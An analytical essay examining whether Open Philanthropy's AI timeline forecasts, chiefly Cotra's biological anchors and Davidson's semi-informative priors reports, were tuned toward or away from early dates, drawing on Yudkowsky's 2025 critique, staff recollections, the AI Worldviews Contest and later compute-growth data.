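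If the aim was only a 10% chance of TAI by 2036, the median could be almost anywhere after 2040. A median near 2050 might then have a 30% chance whether or not she tuned the model for this purpose. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the reader's estimate of the chance that she did should stay at 20%.

The probability for 2036 is a better test of the funding version of the charge. The next table gives illustrative chances for each possible result and shows how each would change the view of a reader who again starts at 20%.

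| Probability of arrival by 2036 | Chance of this result without tuning | Chance if the aim was at least 10% | Likelihood ratio | Reader's new belief in tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 35% | 5% | 1/7 | 3% |
| 5% to 10% | 20% | 15% | 3/4 | 16% |
| 10% to 20% | 25% | 60% | 2.4 | 38% |
| Above 20% | 20% | 20% | 1 | 20% |

On these numbers, Davidson's 8% slightly weakens the accusation, while Cotra's 15% or 18% strengthens it. People who cite modest forecasts in Open Philanthropy's defence tend to miss that a funder may have hoped for such a number, even if it is too low to suggest very short timelines.

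The size of the effect depends on how surprising that number would have been from someone with nothing to gain. It may not have been very surprising, since the mean reply to the survey Karnofsky thought most useful also gave about a 10% chance by the mid-2030s. For a reader who thinks most careful forecasters in 2020 would have landed between 10% and 20%, the ratio is much closer to 1. The ratios for the two reports also can't simply be multiplied, because the authors shared too much for the reports to count as independent.

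### Could the method have given 1%?

A central estimate of 1% by 2036 would have most weakened the funding version of the charge, because it would have been a tenth of the figure Karnofsky relied on and very hard to explain as the result of a search for 10%. The absence of such an estimate is informative only if the method could have produced one.

In its simplest form, Davidson's method could easily give a probability of 1% or lower. With calendar years as trials, a first-trial probability of about 1/1500 gives 1%, and he reported that 1/2000 gives 0.77%. His low estimate was 1.3% before rounding.

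Davidson's central estimate could fall much less. If the first-trial probability drops to 1/1000 and the central weights stay the same, the central estimate is still about 5%. Even for a reader who thinks AGI looked nearly hopeless in 1956, and so sets that probability almost to zero, it is about 3%. This is because Davidson gave a quarter of the initial weight to two estimates that do not use the first-trial probability, one based on the computation in a human lifetime and the other on the computation in evolution. To reach 1% in his low case, he had to remove every estimate based on computation.

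This is probably the best evidence in his report for the funding version of the charge. The biological estimates never fitted his project well, and they kept his central figure well above the result that would have troubled his employer most. But they were a reasonable check on his other method, and a minimum of 3% would have done little to support a threshold of 10%.

Cotra's model could also have produced a probability of 1% by 2036, but only with different weights, because under hers the lifetime anchor alone adds several percentage points. A forecaster who put all the weight on the long-horizon and evolution anchors would get a probability close to zero by 2036, and one who doubted that any affordable amount of computation would be enough could also get a very low number. A critic who suspects that the funder needed a certain answer would therefore do better to question the weights on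 the biological anchors than the choice of 2036.

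## Were these two reports typical of what Open Philanthropy published?

Two modest forecasts would prove little if Open Philanthropy had published a dozen others that expected AGI within ten years. A table in Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* (2021) makes this fairly easy to check. It lists nine pieces of research behind his own forecast. Six came from Open Philanthropy, where he was then co-chief executive. Two of the six, Carlsmith's report on the brain and a history of past AI predictions, don't estimate when powerful AI will arrive. The other four are Cotra's report, Davidson's report on priors, and two studies of economic growth.

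### Forecasts from economic history

Cotra defined TAI by its effect on growth, so a forecast of when the world economy will start growing by 20% or 30% a year is indirectly a forecast of TAI, or of something equally dramatic.

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, looked for a pattern in estimates of world output, which rise from $1.6 billion a year in 10,000 BC to about $74 trillion in 2019. The time output took to double tended to shrink over this period, whereas a fixed growth rate would have kept it constant. The curve that best fits this history reaches infinity in about 2047. On that curve, output rises about sixtyfold each time the number of years left until then falls by a factor of ten, from $500 trillion in 2037 to $30 quadrillion in 2046.

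Roodman hoped that the infinity would become avoidable if he allowed for chance events, such as plagues and wars, that knock an economy off its path. But his model with these events still made it almost certain that output would explode, with a median date of 2047 and a 95% range of 16 years on either side. He did not believe this result, and wrote that a better description of the past "still predicts an impossible future".

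He also tested the model by fitting it to the data before a given year and checking how well it predicted the next figure. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was much higher than the model predicted, and output since 1990 was lower. The recent misses matter more for the date of the explosion, because a model that has overestimated growth for thirty years probably puts that date too early.

A year later, Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, tried to correct Roodman's model, which treats a slow period as bad luck that will soon pass, even though slow growth tends to persist. Davidson divided history into periods in which output grew by a factor of 1.6 and calculated the ratio of each period's growth rate to the one before. For each future period, he multiplied the previous growth rate by one of these ratios, drawn at random with a preference for recent ones.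 The median date for 30% annual growth moved from 2044 to 2093, with a 10% chance of it by 2036 and a 15% chance that it would never happen. He thought this version probably corrected too much.

Davidson had a more basic objection to extrapolating the curve. For most of history, he argued, new ideas raised output, the extra output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop ended in about 1880, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children, and income per person in the leading economies has grown by a steady 2% a year since. AI that could replace workers might restore the loop, because a richer economy could build more of it. But then the growth curve can't be used to predict when powerful AI will arrive, because it describes what might happen afterwards.

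The economist Anton Korinek, who reviewed a draft, agreed. In *Comments on GWP Growth*, he also wrote that AI might take off without any surge in measured output. Official statistics count what people consume and invest, so much of what AI systems used for themselves would not appear in the total.

Davidson therefore had to get his dates for AI from elsewhere. He wanted the chance that, by 2080, AI could do any job that a top-quality person can do remotely. He gave a weight of 0.7 to Cotra's framework and 0.15 each to surveys of AI researchers and his own report on priors:

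0.7 × 50% + 0.15 × 45% + 0.15 × 15% = 44%

The 50% is his own reading of Cotra's framework. It is well below her best guess of about 70%, mainly because he had less faith in the short-horizon anchor. After allowing for the possibility that such AI would not cause explosive growth, he gave about a 30% chance that a decade or more of 30% growth would begin before 2100. He said he might have answered 15% or 60% on a different day. The main report claims only that the chance is above 10%.

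### What the economists thought

Benjamin Jones, who had written about AI and growth with the economists Philippe Aghion and Chad Jones, was one of the two reviewers who thought 30% growth much less likely than Davidson did. In *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, he praised the report's balance but called 30% growth "very unlikely", and declined to give a number.

His main reason was bottlenecks. When people get very good at producing something, its price falls and it shrinks as a share of the economy. In 2018, one Illinois farmer with a combine harvester brought in 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours, yet farming, once about half of American output, is now only a couple of percent. Whatever remains slow and expensive limits growth. Jones estimated that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income per person would rise by only 50%.

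Davidson replied that a standard assumption about how easily some tasks can substitute for others gives a larger figure. If half the tasks have productivity a and the other half have productivity b, output is

(½a^ρ + ½b^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ is usually about −½. Output is 1 when a and b are both 1. As a goes to infinity, a^ρ goes to zero and output rises to (½)^(−2), or 4. This is a fair correction, but it doesn't rescue explosive growth. An economy growing by 30% a year quadruples in a little over five years, while a decade at that rate requires almost a fourteenfold increase. AI would have to keep moving into new tasks, which Davidson thought it could do, perhaps by designing robots or inventing ways to extend life. Jones allowed that a decade of such growth was more plausible than a century of it.

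Other specialists were even further from Davidson's view. In Christensen's 2018 survey of growth experts, none gave even a 10% chance that income per person would grow by more than 6% a year on average until 2100. Davidson pointed out that the experts hadn't been asked about AI and rated their own expertise at only about 6 out of 10.

A critic of Open Philanthropy would expect roughly this gap. Davidson asked whether economics gave strong reasons to dismiss Cotra's probabilities as too high. That question favours the existing estimate, which stands unless someone refutes it. But the disagreement was about the whole century, so it is weak evidence about whether anyone was trying to make AI look imminent.

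### Karnofsky's overall forecast

In the same 2021 post, Karnofsky gave TAI more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. The table lists his forecast with those from the four reports, earliest first. The growth forecasts are for 30% annual growth, and the forecast in the report on priors is for AGI.

| Forecast | By 2036 | Median | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run growth (2020) | Between 10% and 30% | About 2044 | Nearly certain |
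| Biological anchors (2020) | 15% or 18% | About 2050 | About 80% |
| Karnofsky's overall forecast (2021) | More than 10% | About 2060 | About 67% |
| Explosive growth (2021) | No overall figure | After 2100 | About 30% |
| Semi-informative priors (2021) | 8% | After 2100 | 20% |

None of these forecasts comes close to very short timelines, and the earliest median comes from a model whose maker didn't believe its prediction. So the two modest reports weren't rare exceptions among alarming ones. But they aren't equally typical. Cotra's dates are somewhat earlier than Karnofsky's overall forecast, while Davidson's report on priors has the lowest figures in the table, so anyone who cites its 8% to defend Open Philanthropy is using the organization's most cautious forecast.

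In 2022, a team entered a critique of Karnofsky's post in a contest run by Training for Good. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* compares his figures with the three sources that gave dated probabilities for advanced AI: a survey of AI researchers, Cotra's report and Davidson's report on priors. The team read the numbers from each source independently and found that he had reported them accurately. They then fitted curves to each source's probabilities for 2036 and 2100, combined them in several ways, and concluded that his forecast was reasonable.

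The match was weakest for 2060. Karnofsky gave 50%, but none of the team's curves went above 42%. The gap probably comes from the curves, because the ones fitted to Cotra's report give only about 40% by 2060, even though her median was 2050.

The team also noted that six of Karnofsky's nine pieces came from his own organisation, and suggested that he add other sources and say how much weight each one had. They judged the outside reviewers of the Open Philanthropy reports credible but did not examine the reviews. Their exercise is therefore good evidence that Karnofsky didn't exaggerate his sources, but it can't show whether the sources themselves leaned towards early dates.

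One of Karnofsky's choices did favour an earlier date. The survey had asked some researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when all jobs would be automated. The second group gave much later dates. Karnofsky used the first group's dates and noted that a minority of respondents had answered differently worded questions. Davidson gave the two versions equal weight.

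### How much the most cautious report counted

Karnofsky's forecast for 2036 is only slightly above Davidson's, if "more than 10%" means something near 10%. The gap is much wider for later years. Karnofsky gave about 50% for 2060 and Davidson 13%, and for 2100 they gave 67% and 20%.

Karnofsky didn't publish any weights, but we can estimate what they would have been if he had taken a weighted average of his three sources. For 2100, the survey gave about 70% and Cotra about 80%. If those two counted equally, the report on priors would need a weight of about 15% to bring the average down to his forecast of two thirds. For 2060, it would need only about 5%. Equal weights on all three would have given 57% for 2100.

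The 15% is also the weight Davidson gave his own report when he estimated the chance of powerful AI by 2080. He had good reason to keep it low, since a forecaster who has seen what AI can do shouldn't give equal weight to an estimate that leaves out that evidence.

Davidson designed the report as a starting point, though, so a better test is how much evidence it would take to move from his figures to Karnofsky's. Moving from 13% to 50% multiplies the odds by almost 7, and moving from 20% to 67% multiplies them by 8. The other evidence would therefore have to be seven or eight times as likely in a world where TAI arrives by those dates as in one where it doesn't. That is a lot of evidence to get from Cotra's draft and a survey whose respondents, in Karnofsky's own view, showed signs of not having thought very hard about the question. For 2036, moving from 8% to 10% multiplies the odds by only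 1.3.

The report on priors therefore had little influence on what Open Philanthropy's leadership said about the later decades. Davidson's framework still produced a low number, 8%, and he published it. But that figure is better evidence about how he built the framework than about how cautious the organisation was.

### Cotra's revision in 2022

Cotra published new personal estimates two years after finishing her report. Her median for transformative AI moved from about 2050 to about 2040, and her probability that it would arrive by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%. She gave a 15% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2050.

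She thought the most important change was a lower bar for TAI. In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially in science. She now thought that automating most AI research might be enough. If researchers are ten years away from building an AI scientist, and they acquire AI systems that make their field progress ten times faster, the AI scientist is then only about a year away.

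This also made long training examples seem less necessary. Cotra had seen little evidence since 2020 that training models to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as people do was becoming cheap. But an AI that writes code for AI research could work without that ability, since it has a huge supply of existing code to learn from and can often find out quickly whether an idea works. She therefore put significant weight on something close to a scaled-up language model, with an effective horizon of about one second, compared with an average of 32 seconds for her old short-horizon anchor.

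Her other reasons mattered less. Profitable AI products would attract more money for research on chips and algorithms, and AI systems might do part of that research themselves. Deep learning had not stalled between 2020 and 2022, as it could have. Results on some benchmarks had improved faster than forecasters expected. She also corrected her starting price for computation, which had been too high.

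Some evidence pointed to longer timelines. New experiments suggested that a model of a given size should train on more data than researchers had thought. Because Cotra started from the size of the brain, this raised her estimate of the computation needed. One reader found that odd, since the experiments had revealed a more efficient way to train models, which ought to bring TAI closer.

Readers also noticed that the new probabilities rose unevenly. Cotra had put the probability at 10% by about 2026, then added only five percentage points over the next four years and twenty over the six after that. She agreed that the figure for 2026 looked a bit high. The yearly chance also fell from almost 4% in the late 2030s to 1% in the 2040s. She defended that drop by arguing that spending on training couldn't keep growing so quickly once it reached tens of billions of dollars.

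### Davidson's model of AI research

In 2023, Davidson published a new version of the biological anchors model that allowed AI to speed up its own development. Cotra's version had assumed that chips and algorithms would improve along fixed trends. Astral Codex Ten reports that Davidson's change moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043.

The two revisions partly reflect the same change of mind. Cotra's update already included the idea that AI would contribute to AI research, and she thanked Davidson for working it out in detail.

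### Does it matter that the dates kept getting earlier?

A forecaster who expects to raise a probability next year should raise it now. More exactly, today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold later, each weighted by its chance. Suppose a forecaster at 15% is waiting for news that has a one in four chance of raising the figure to 35%. If the news goes the other way, the figure has to fall to about 8%, because

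0.25 × 35% + 0.75 × 8.3% = 15%

So if outsiders can reliably predict which way a forecaster will move, something is wrong with the forecasts. But a single large rise is weak evidence of a problem, because the same rule allows a well-calibrated forecaster who starts at 15% to reach 35% at some later point in up to 43% of cases (15/35).

A few revisions in the same direction don't show much either. If each were equally likely to make the date earlier or later, two would go in the same direction half the time, and three would a quarter of the time. These revisions were also far from independent. Karnofsky could count as a third case, since he wrote in 2021 that the research had made him more convinced that this could be the most important century in history. But much of that research was Cotra's and Davidson's.

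AI progressed faster than people expected, which is an innocent explanation for part of Cotra's revision. However, she listed her reasons roughly in order of importance, and the surprising results were near the bottom. Her top reason was a new view of what would count as transformative, which she could have reached in 2020. Kokotajlo, who expected TAI much earlier than she did, was among several people she thanked for discussions that led to this view and to her greater confidence in short horizons.

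Cotra discussed the danger of bias herself. Most of her friends believed in short timelines. She constantly heard that her dates were too late and very rarely that they were too early, although she thought almost everyone outside her circle would have said the opposite. She spent hardly any time imagining worlds in which AI progressed slowly. She also had a reason not to change her forecast much, because a large change would make her earlier judgement look worse. She didn't know which bias was stronger.

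This is some of the best direct evidence for the community version of the charge, and it comes from Cotra herself. It applies more to her revision than to the original report. If she had tuned her 2020 model to give early dates, later evidence would probably have led her to make them later. Instead, she made them a decade earlier, largely by lowering a threshold she had initially set high.

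## What did its staff believe and fund, and why was it also accused of expecting AI too late?

Yudkowsky thinks Open Philanthropy made AI look too far away, whereas most critics of AI forecasting worry that it makes the technology look too close. In December 2025, he posted *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two websites where people discuss AI risk. He believed that Open Philanthropy, and effective altruists more widely, had expected AI too late and underrated the chance that it would ruin humanity's future. He also believed that these views had determined funding and that their holders had promoted them to the detriment of better ones. He had been telling people this in private, so he asked anyone with contrary evidence to correct him.

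Open Philanthropy's beliefs mattered this much because of its wealth. Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that it had $20 billion, probably most of the money in the field. Yudkowsky also had a personal stake, since his organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had sought its grants. He recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that two reports represented its outlook, and that MIRI should expect funding decisions to be based on roughly those views. The reports were Cotra's and one by Carlsmith, which put the risk from power-seeking AI at about 5%.

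### The steamship

Yudkowsky thought that conceding a 10% chance of AGI by 2036 was part of the harm Open Philanthropy did, and not a point in its favour. Suppose your steamship has hit an iceberg and you are shouting at everyone to get to the lifeboats. A few passengers are starting to listen when someone who looks much more authoritative presents an expert analysis giving a 10% chance that the ship will take on enough water to sink as early as next week. Taken alone, that is a warning, but passengers who were about to move will conclude that they can stay where they are.

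The comparison assumes the point in dispute, because in the story the ship really is sinking. A forum member called titotal objected that nobody could yet call the timelines bad, since AGI had not arrived. The comparison also assumes that some passengers would otherwise have gone to the boats. Between 2016 and 2020, most people thought AGI was a long way off or never considered it, so a rich funder that gave it a 10% chance within 20 years may well have alarmed more people than it calmed. Yudkowsky doubted this. He thought the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 finally made people listen, and that Open Philanthropy's opinions did clear harm after that.

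He said he would change his mind if he saw that people who expected AI within 30 years, or put the chance of ruin above 10%, had real power over large amounts of money before ChatGPT, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind their views. Friendly internal debate and forum posts by mid-level employees wouldn't count.

Yudkowsky chose ChatGPT's release as the cut-off because it changed which opinions were embarrassing. He suspected that Open Philanthropy's staff had settled on whatever views would be best received overall by the people they cared about. Before ChatGPT, someone could lose others' respect by giving a median forecast for AI less than 30 years away. That risk then disappeared, so such a forecast became little evidence of how a person thinks. The cut-off is reasonable, but it leaves only evidence that is at least three years old.

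### What people remember believing

The most important reply came from Karnofsky, who had overseen the AI risk work from 2016 to 2022. He had joined Anthropic by the time he wrote it, according to the encyclopedia article *Holden Karnofsky*. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he said that his 2021 forecast, which had a median of about 2060, also described his thinking for several years earlier. So Yudkowsky was right about at least the most important member of the leadership, whose median was about ten years later than Cotra's.

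Karnofsky now put the chance of TAI by about 2031 above 50%. He accepted that this might mean his old timelines were bad, depending on how foreseeable the change had been, and acknowledged that Kokotajlo had been closer to the truth in an earlier exchange. He said in his own defence that he knew of very few people who had publicly said anything equally specific and more accurate.

In the 2021 forecast, he also said he could sympathise with someone who gave TAI a 40–50% chance by 2036, but would struggle to understand anyone who gave it less than 10%. Davidson had published his 8% estimate eight months earlier. That estimate was for AGI, so the two don't contradict each other. Still, an employee fitting a report to his boss's opinions would probably have avoided a figure below 10%.

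Other people remembered earlier expectations among staff and advisers. The table includes only beliefs from before ChatGPT.

| Who recalls it | Whose beliefs | What they expected |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | His own, in 2021 and for several years before | A median of about 2060 |
| A researcher at a centre that Open Philanthropy funded | The organisation as a whole, around 2020 | A median about 30 years away |
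| Buck Shlegeris | Many of the staff | Medians less than 30 years away |
| MacAskill | People close to the organisation | Earlier dates than in Cotra's report |
| MacAskill | Close advisers to its staff, in 2017 | AI in 10 to 20 years |

These memories are compatible if the staff disagreed with one another. If some had medians 20 years away and others 40, the organisation would have seemed to outsiders to expect AI in about 30. One commenter in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* recalled signs of such disagreement in Cotra's report, in footnotes where she said that advisers she respected had shorter timelines, partly because they disagreed with her about horizon lengths. The commenter also thought that many effective altruists at the time expected AI even later than Cotra did, and that her report therefore moved them in the right direction.

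### Where the money went

A funder may have good reason to prepare for a date it thinks unlikely, so its beliefs about dates don't settle Yudkowsky's complaint about funding. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a funder gives AI a 20% chance of arriving within 15 years. A quick project would do ten units of good, but only if AI comes that early. A slow project would do two units, but only if AI comes later, when many more people will be working on the problem. On average, the quick project would do 0.2 × 10 = 2 units of good and the slow one 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, so the funder should choose the quick project even though it thinks AI is four times as likely to come later.

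Shlegeris, who has been chief technology officer of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, said many staff believed that the scenarios in which AI came early and was dangerous were the easiest to influence. He thought most of the AI safety money went to work aimed at those scenarios. He also thought the organisation's grants would have been very different if it had chosen them on the assumption that AI was over 30 years away and the risk was below 10%. His main documentary evidence was the remark in Karnofsky's 2016 statement that the 10% view affected how highly AI ranked.

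Karnofsky similarly said that between 2016 and 2022 he spent a lot of time asking what the organisation should do if it had only ten, five or three years left, and whether it was already doing those things. He thought that odds of 10% to 50% by 2036 were reason enough to act quickly. He compared himself to a financial trader, who has to know whether to buy or sell a share and how to limit the risk, but doesn't need to work out the full range of prices it might reach.

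He also thought that following the advice of people with the shortest timelines would often have made the grants worse. Many of them wanted more money for technical research and less for policy. Some wanted the organisation to maximise the amount it gave away. He didn't wish he had done more of this, even assuming AGI was a year away.

Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He thought that a funder who says AI is probably far off, but offers money for papers just in case, ends up with papers that do more harm than good. This would happen partly because of who applies and partly because researchers know what pleases their funder. Shlegeris called this a poor account of what the staff were like. He also thought the steamship comparison failed, because for it to hold, its expert would also have to be one of the main people preparing for the ship to sink quickly.

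The researcher in the table's second row remembered working at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Open Philanthropy funded, and asking an Open Philanthropy employee what they believed about some question. The employee refused to answer because they didn't want grantees to adopt the funder's opinions. Yudkowsky, by contrast, remembered staff telling him exactly what those opinions were. Both could have happened, since different employees may have behaved differently, and grantees could read the published reports in any case.

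If Shlegeris and Karnofsky are right, Yudkowsky was wrong to think a median of 30 years determined the grants. But their defence helps a critic who makes the funding version of the charge, since Karnofsky says a modest chance of AI arriving soon was more than enough to justify the grants.

### The model that came out two months after ChatGPT

Davidson's 2023 model, in which AI speeds up its own development, is the best evidence that staff were already working towards earlier dates. He introduced it in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* as part of his work for Open Philanthropy. He thanked Kokotajlo, who expected AI much sooner than most of the staff, for writing most of the section that explains the framework.

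Somebody who had done much of the engineering for the model said Davidson's report was essentially finished before ChatGPT came out, although it appeared about two months afterwards. Davidson had the basic argument in a spreadsheet by December 2021, then spent a year adding features, answering feedback and checking how far the results depended on his assumptions. A cynic might otherwise suspect that Open Philanthropy had held the report back until early dates became respectable. The researcher from the Center for Human-Compatible AI added that two months would be remarkably quick for a large, dysfunctional organisation to notice a change in opinion, reverse its policy, and polish and release a long report.

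That answers the cynic fairly well, but it doesn't meet Yudkowsky's test. A spreadsheet does not control grants, and Open Philanthropy did not publicly endorse the result until after his cut-off. Cotra's revised median of 2040 comes closer, because she published it in August 2022, when 2040 was only 18 years away and she was already well known for the earlier report. But she gave it as a personal estimate in a forum post, the kind of evidence he had ruled out.

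### Eight forecasts from Oxford

Yudkowsky had also accused "Oxford EA", meaning effective altruists in and around the university. One reply gave figures from 2017, when Ord asked well-known staff at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, to draw curves showing how likely they thought AGI was by each year, without seeing one another's answers. The eight medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle of these is 2034, then 17 years away, and leaving out any one person wouldn't change it. Ord's own median was 2034.

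None of these eight people took part as Open Philanthropy staff, so their answers show what some people intellectually close to the organisation believed, not what its employees thought. Six of the eight had medians at least 15 years earlier than the one Cotra published three years later. Only the person who answered 2024 had very short timelines.

MacAskill remembered 2017 as the year of a "Great AI Timelines Scare". A couple of leading safety researchers had begun to argue that AGI might be five years away, and the game-playing systems AlphaGo and AlphaZero had frightened people. He thought those researchers had been right that scaling up AI systems was important but had expected AGI much too soon. He said his own views on timelines at the time had been wrong, and asked people not to treat them as typical of Oxford.

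He remembered the median of Ord's forecast as 15 years away, but the median on Ord's saved curve was 17 years away. The error is small and obviously innocent, but almost everything else in this dispute rests on memories that nobody can check against a saved record.

### Why the reports might have been later than private beliefs

If people inside Open Philanthropy expected AI sooner than its reports forecast, the reports didn't simply repeat what their authors heard at work, which counts against the charge that the frameworks were built to confirm short timelines. This evidence is weaker for Cotra's report than for Davidson's, because her median was later than those of many colleagues but earlier than Karnofsky's, while Davidson's forecast was later than all of them.

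The simplest explanation is that the authors followed their methods. Davidson set out to ignore most of what his colleagues knew about AI, so there was little reason to expect him to reproduce their opinions. Owen Cotton-Barratt thought Yudkowsky was right about the direction of the difference between their beliefs but overstated its size. He saw the reports as honest attempts to work out what was true and let others argue with the reasoning. He agreed that writing them at a large funder was a complication, but thought it was a minor one.

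Another possibility is that the authors or their managers wanted to sound respectable. The evidence is mostly indirect. One commenter had heard that academics interviewed by Open Philanthropy's staff about AI dismissed MIRI as cranks, and that the staff feared for their own credibility. According to the same commenter, Open Philanthropy wrote in its account of a grant to MIRI that any amount from $500,000 to $1.5 million would have been reasonable, and that it chose the lowest partly for the signal it would send. Someone else wondered whether the organisation had written some of its reports to convince outside sceptics that its work was legitimate.

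Concern about reputation may well have affected whom Open Philanthropy was willing to associate with, but its effect on the forecasts is harder to see. People anxious to avoid seeming strange to academics would hardly have published Roodman's curve or Davidson's report on explosive growth.

The last explanation is secrecy. One commenter remembered a confidential talk in 2018 by about two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy or advised it on AI. The speakers wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted that nobody repeat this outside. They feared that other people would hear that AI was important and join in, without hearing that it was dangerous. The commenter thought this secrecy significantly affected what Open Philanthropy said in public. Cotra's request that readers not share her main charts suggests a similar concern. But she still released the numbers, and nobody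 has produced evidence that she or Davidson moved their forecasts to later dates to keep a secret.

These explanations matter because only the first makes the modest forecasts a good defence. If the forecasters were protecting a reputation or a secret, a low number reflects their caution in public and is little evidence of whether they were open to an unwelcome answer. A suspicious reader could combine the two accusations and argue that Open Philanthropy wanted a probability high enough to justify its grants but low enough to sound sensible. Cotra's 15% by 2036 would fit that theory, but a careful forecaster with no such motives could easily have given the same number.

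Private forecasts from before the reports would help distinguish these possibilities. Ord's exercise shows that collecting them takes little work. A commenter suggested keeping the forecasts private at first but publishing a hash, a short code calculated from the document that contains them. Anyone who later sees the document can repeat the calculation and confirm that it hasn't changed.

Without such records, the memories are somewhat less trustworthy. By 2025, having expected AI early made people look good, and several of Open Philanthropy's defenders had worked with it or taken its money. Karnofsky's account deserves the most weight, because he published the forecast in 2021 and it now makes him look worse.

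### The AI Worldviews Contest

Open Philanthropy launched the AI Worldviews Contest in March 2023 to find new considerations that might change its views on when TAI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. Schukraft announced six winners that September.

| Prize | Winner | Main argument |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | Financial markets do not expect AGI within 30 years |
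| $50,000 | Quintin Pope | Evolution gives no reason to expect AI's abilities to suddenly outrun efforts to keep it safe |
| $37,500 | David Wheaton | AI has less than a 1% chance, by default, of only pretending to share its developers' aims |
| $37,500 | Zach Freitas-Groff | Comparable cases can give a starting estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe |
| $25,000 | Michael Cohen | AI that learns by imitating people is probably not a threat to human survival |
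| $25,000 | Alex Bates | The risk looks lower when forecasters allow for uncertainty at each step |

Open Philanthropy separately awarded $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament in which superforecasters had expected slower progress and less danger than Open Philanthropy did. Schukraft called the tournament's results the best recent challenge to the organisation's worldview.

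Yudkowsky complained, correctly, that all the prize money had gone to people arguing for later or safer AI. He said he could have predicted this, because an organisation that wants to look daring will pay for criticism that pushes it further in the direction it already prefers. Ted Sanders, who had entered the contest, was disappointed that five of the six winning entries were about risk and only one about dates. At least one entry, by Marius Hobbhahn, took the other side. It discussed disagreements with Cotra's model that lead to shorter timelines, and it won nothing.

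When asked how far the contest had changed Open Philanthropy's views, Schukraft said that the organisation had no single view and that even among the judges, the winning entries hadn't collectively moved opinions "a ton". He wasn't surprised that the winners were more sceptical of AI risk than the staff, since the contest sought the best challenges to what the staff believed.

But an argument that AI would come sooner would also have challenged them, at least those with medians decades away. His answer suggests that the staff believed they took AI seriously and their critics didn't. That is understandable for an organisation that had spent years answering sceptics, but it means the contest was better suited to finding out whether the staff expected AI too soon than whether they expected it too late.

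The contest is weak evidence against the charge, because staff paid people to argue that they were wrong and gave the prizes to sceptics. It would be stronger evidence if the entries had changed many minds. The judges also sometimes liked a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected. One participant in the later dispute believed Open Philanthropy would never have run the contest if the Future Fund had not announced a similar one and then collapsed along with FTX.

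It is odd for Yudkowsky to cite the contest as evidence, because it took place after ChatGPT's release and he had ruled out opinions formed after that point on the grounds that the social pressure had changed. He could reply that rewarding arguments for later dates was even worse once arguments for early ones had become respectable. But then his theory would need another motive for the judges, who no longer had to favor later dates to avoid contemptuous looks.

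Yudkowsky extended the theory to the superforecasters, suggesting that they might have guessed which kind of disagreement Open Philanthropy secretly wanted. The timing makes this less likely, because Open Philanthropy hadn't funded the tournament and recommended its $6.3 million in grants to the institute only afterwards. One commenter also pointed out that the superforecasters expected the largest training run to cost $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050, whereas Cotra had expected $1 billion by 2025. People trying to please Open Philanthropy would surely have given higher numbers. The commenter added that the opposite story was just as easy to tell, in which the organisation wants forecasters more extreme than itself so that it looks moderate. Yudkowsky conceded that he should put more weight on the possibility that the superforecasters were honestly wrong.

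### Do complaints from both sides show balance?

An organisation accused of expecting AI both too early and too late has not necessarily got it about right. A forecast that never changed with the evidence could also draw both complaints.

Whether a forecast attracts criticism from both sides depends largely on who the critics are. One commenter estimated that Yudkowsky's own median was between 2028 and 2030, based on his even-odds bet in 2017 that AI would kill everyone by 2030 and his remark in December 2022 about whether children conceived then would live to see kindergarten. Yudkowsky had described the bet as not very serious, and maintained that his real answer to Cotra was that neither of them knew. If the commenter is right, Yudkowsky would have thought a median of 2040 too late as well. Most economists who study growth would have thought it much too early. Any median between those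 two views would have drawn both complaints, even if somebody had picked it in advance.

The two accusations also overlap. Yudkowsky described Open Philanthropy's staff as very earnest people who failed to notice how much their friends and funders influenced their beliefs. That is close to the community version of the charge, except that he thinks the influence made their dates too late. If he and the critics on the other side are both partly right, staff may have heard too many arguments for early AI from their friends while worrying too much about what academics would think. Those pressures could have cancelled out in the published dates, but only by luck.

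## What does AI progress up to December 2026 show about these forecasts?

Nobody can yet score the probabilities that Cotra and Davidson gave for 2036, because ten years remain and AI has met neither of their definitions. It can't do virtually every cognitive task as well as a person, and no existing system could make the world economy grow ten times faster.

Even in 2037, the outcome will be a weak test of Davidson's forecast. If AGI has arrived, a forecaster who gave it a 50% chance will have put about six times as much probability on the truth as Davidson, who gave it 8%. If it hasn't, Davidson will have put 92% on the truth, less than twice the other forecaster's 50%. Neither result can show whether 8% was the right number in 2021, because events with an 8% chance sometimes happen.

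The inputs are easier to check. Both authors had to predict how quickly computation would get cheaper, how much companies would spend on it, and how much more efficiently algorithms would use it. Six years of data now exist on all three.

### How the growth rates compare

In 2025, John Crox compared Davidson's 2023 model, in which AI speeds up its own development, with newer data from Epoch AI. In February 2026, Scott Alexander used the comparison on Astral Codex Ten to explain why Cotra's dates now looked about twenty years too late. The table shows Alexander's figures for how much each quantity grew per year. The expected figure for computation is the expected total divided by the figure for algorithms.

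| Yearly growth | Expected by Cotra and Davidson | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | About 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute (the two multiplied) | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

Crox's own summary has a wider gap, with about 2.5 expected and 12 measured. On either set of figures, the models' forecasts were much too slow. With Alexander's figures, the shortfall compounds to a factor of about 230 over five years.

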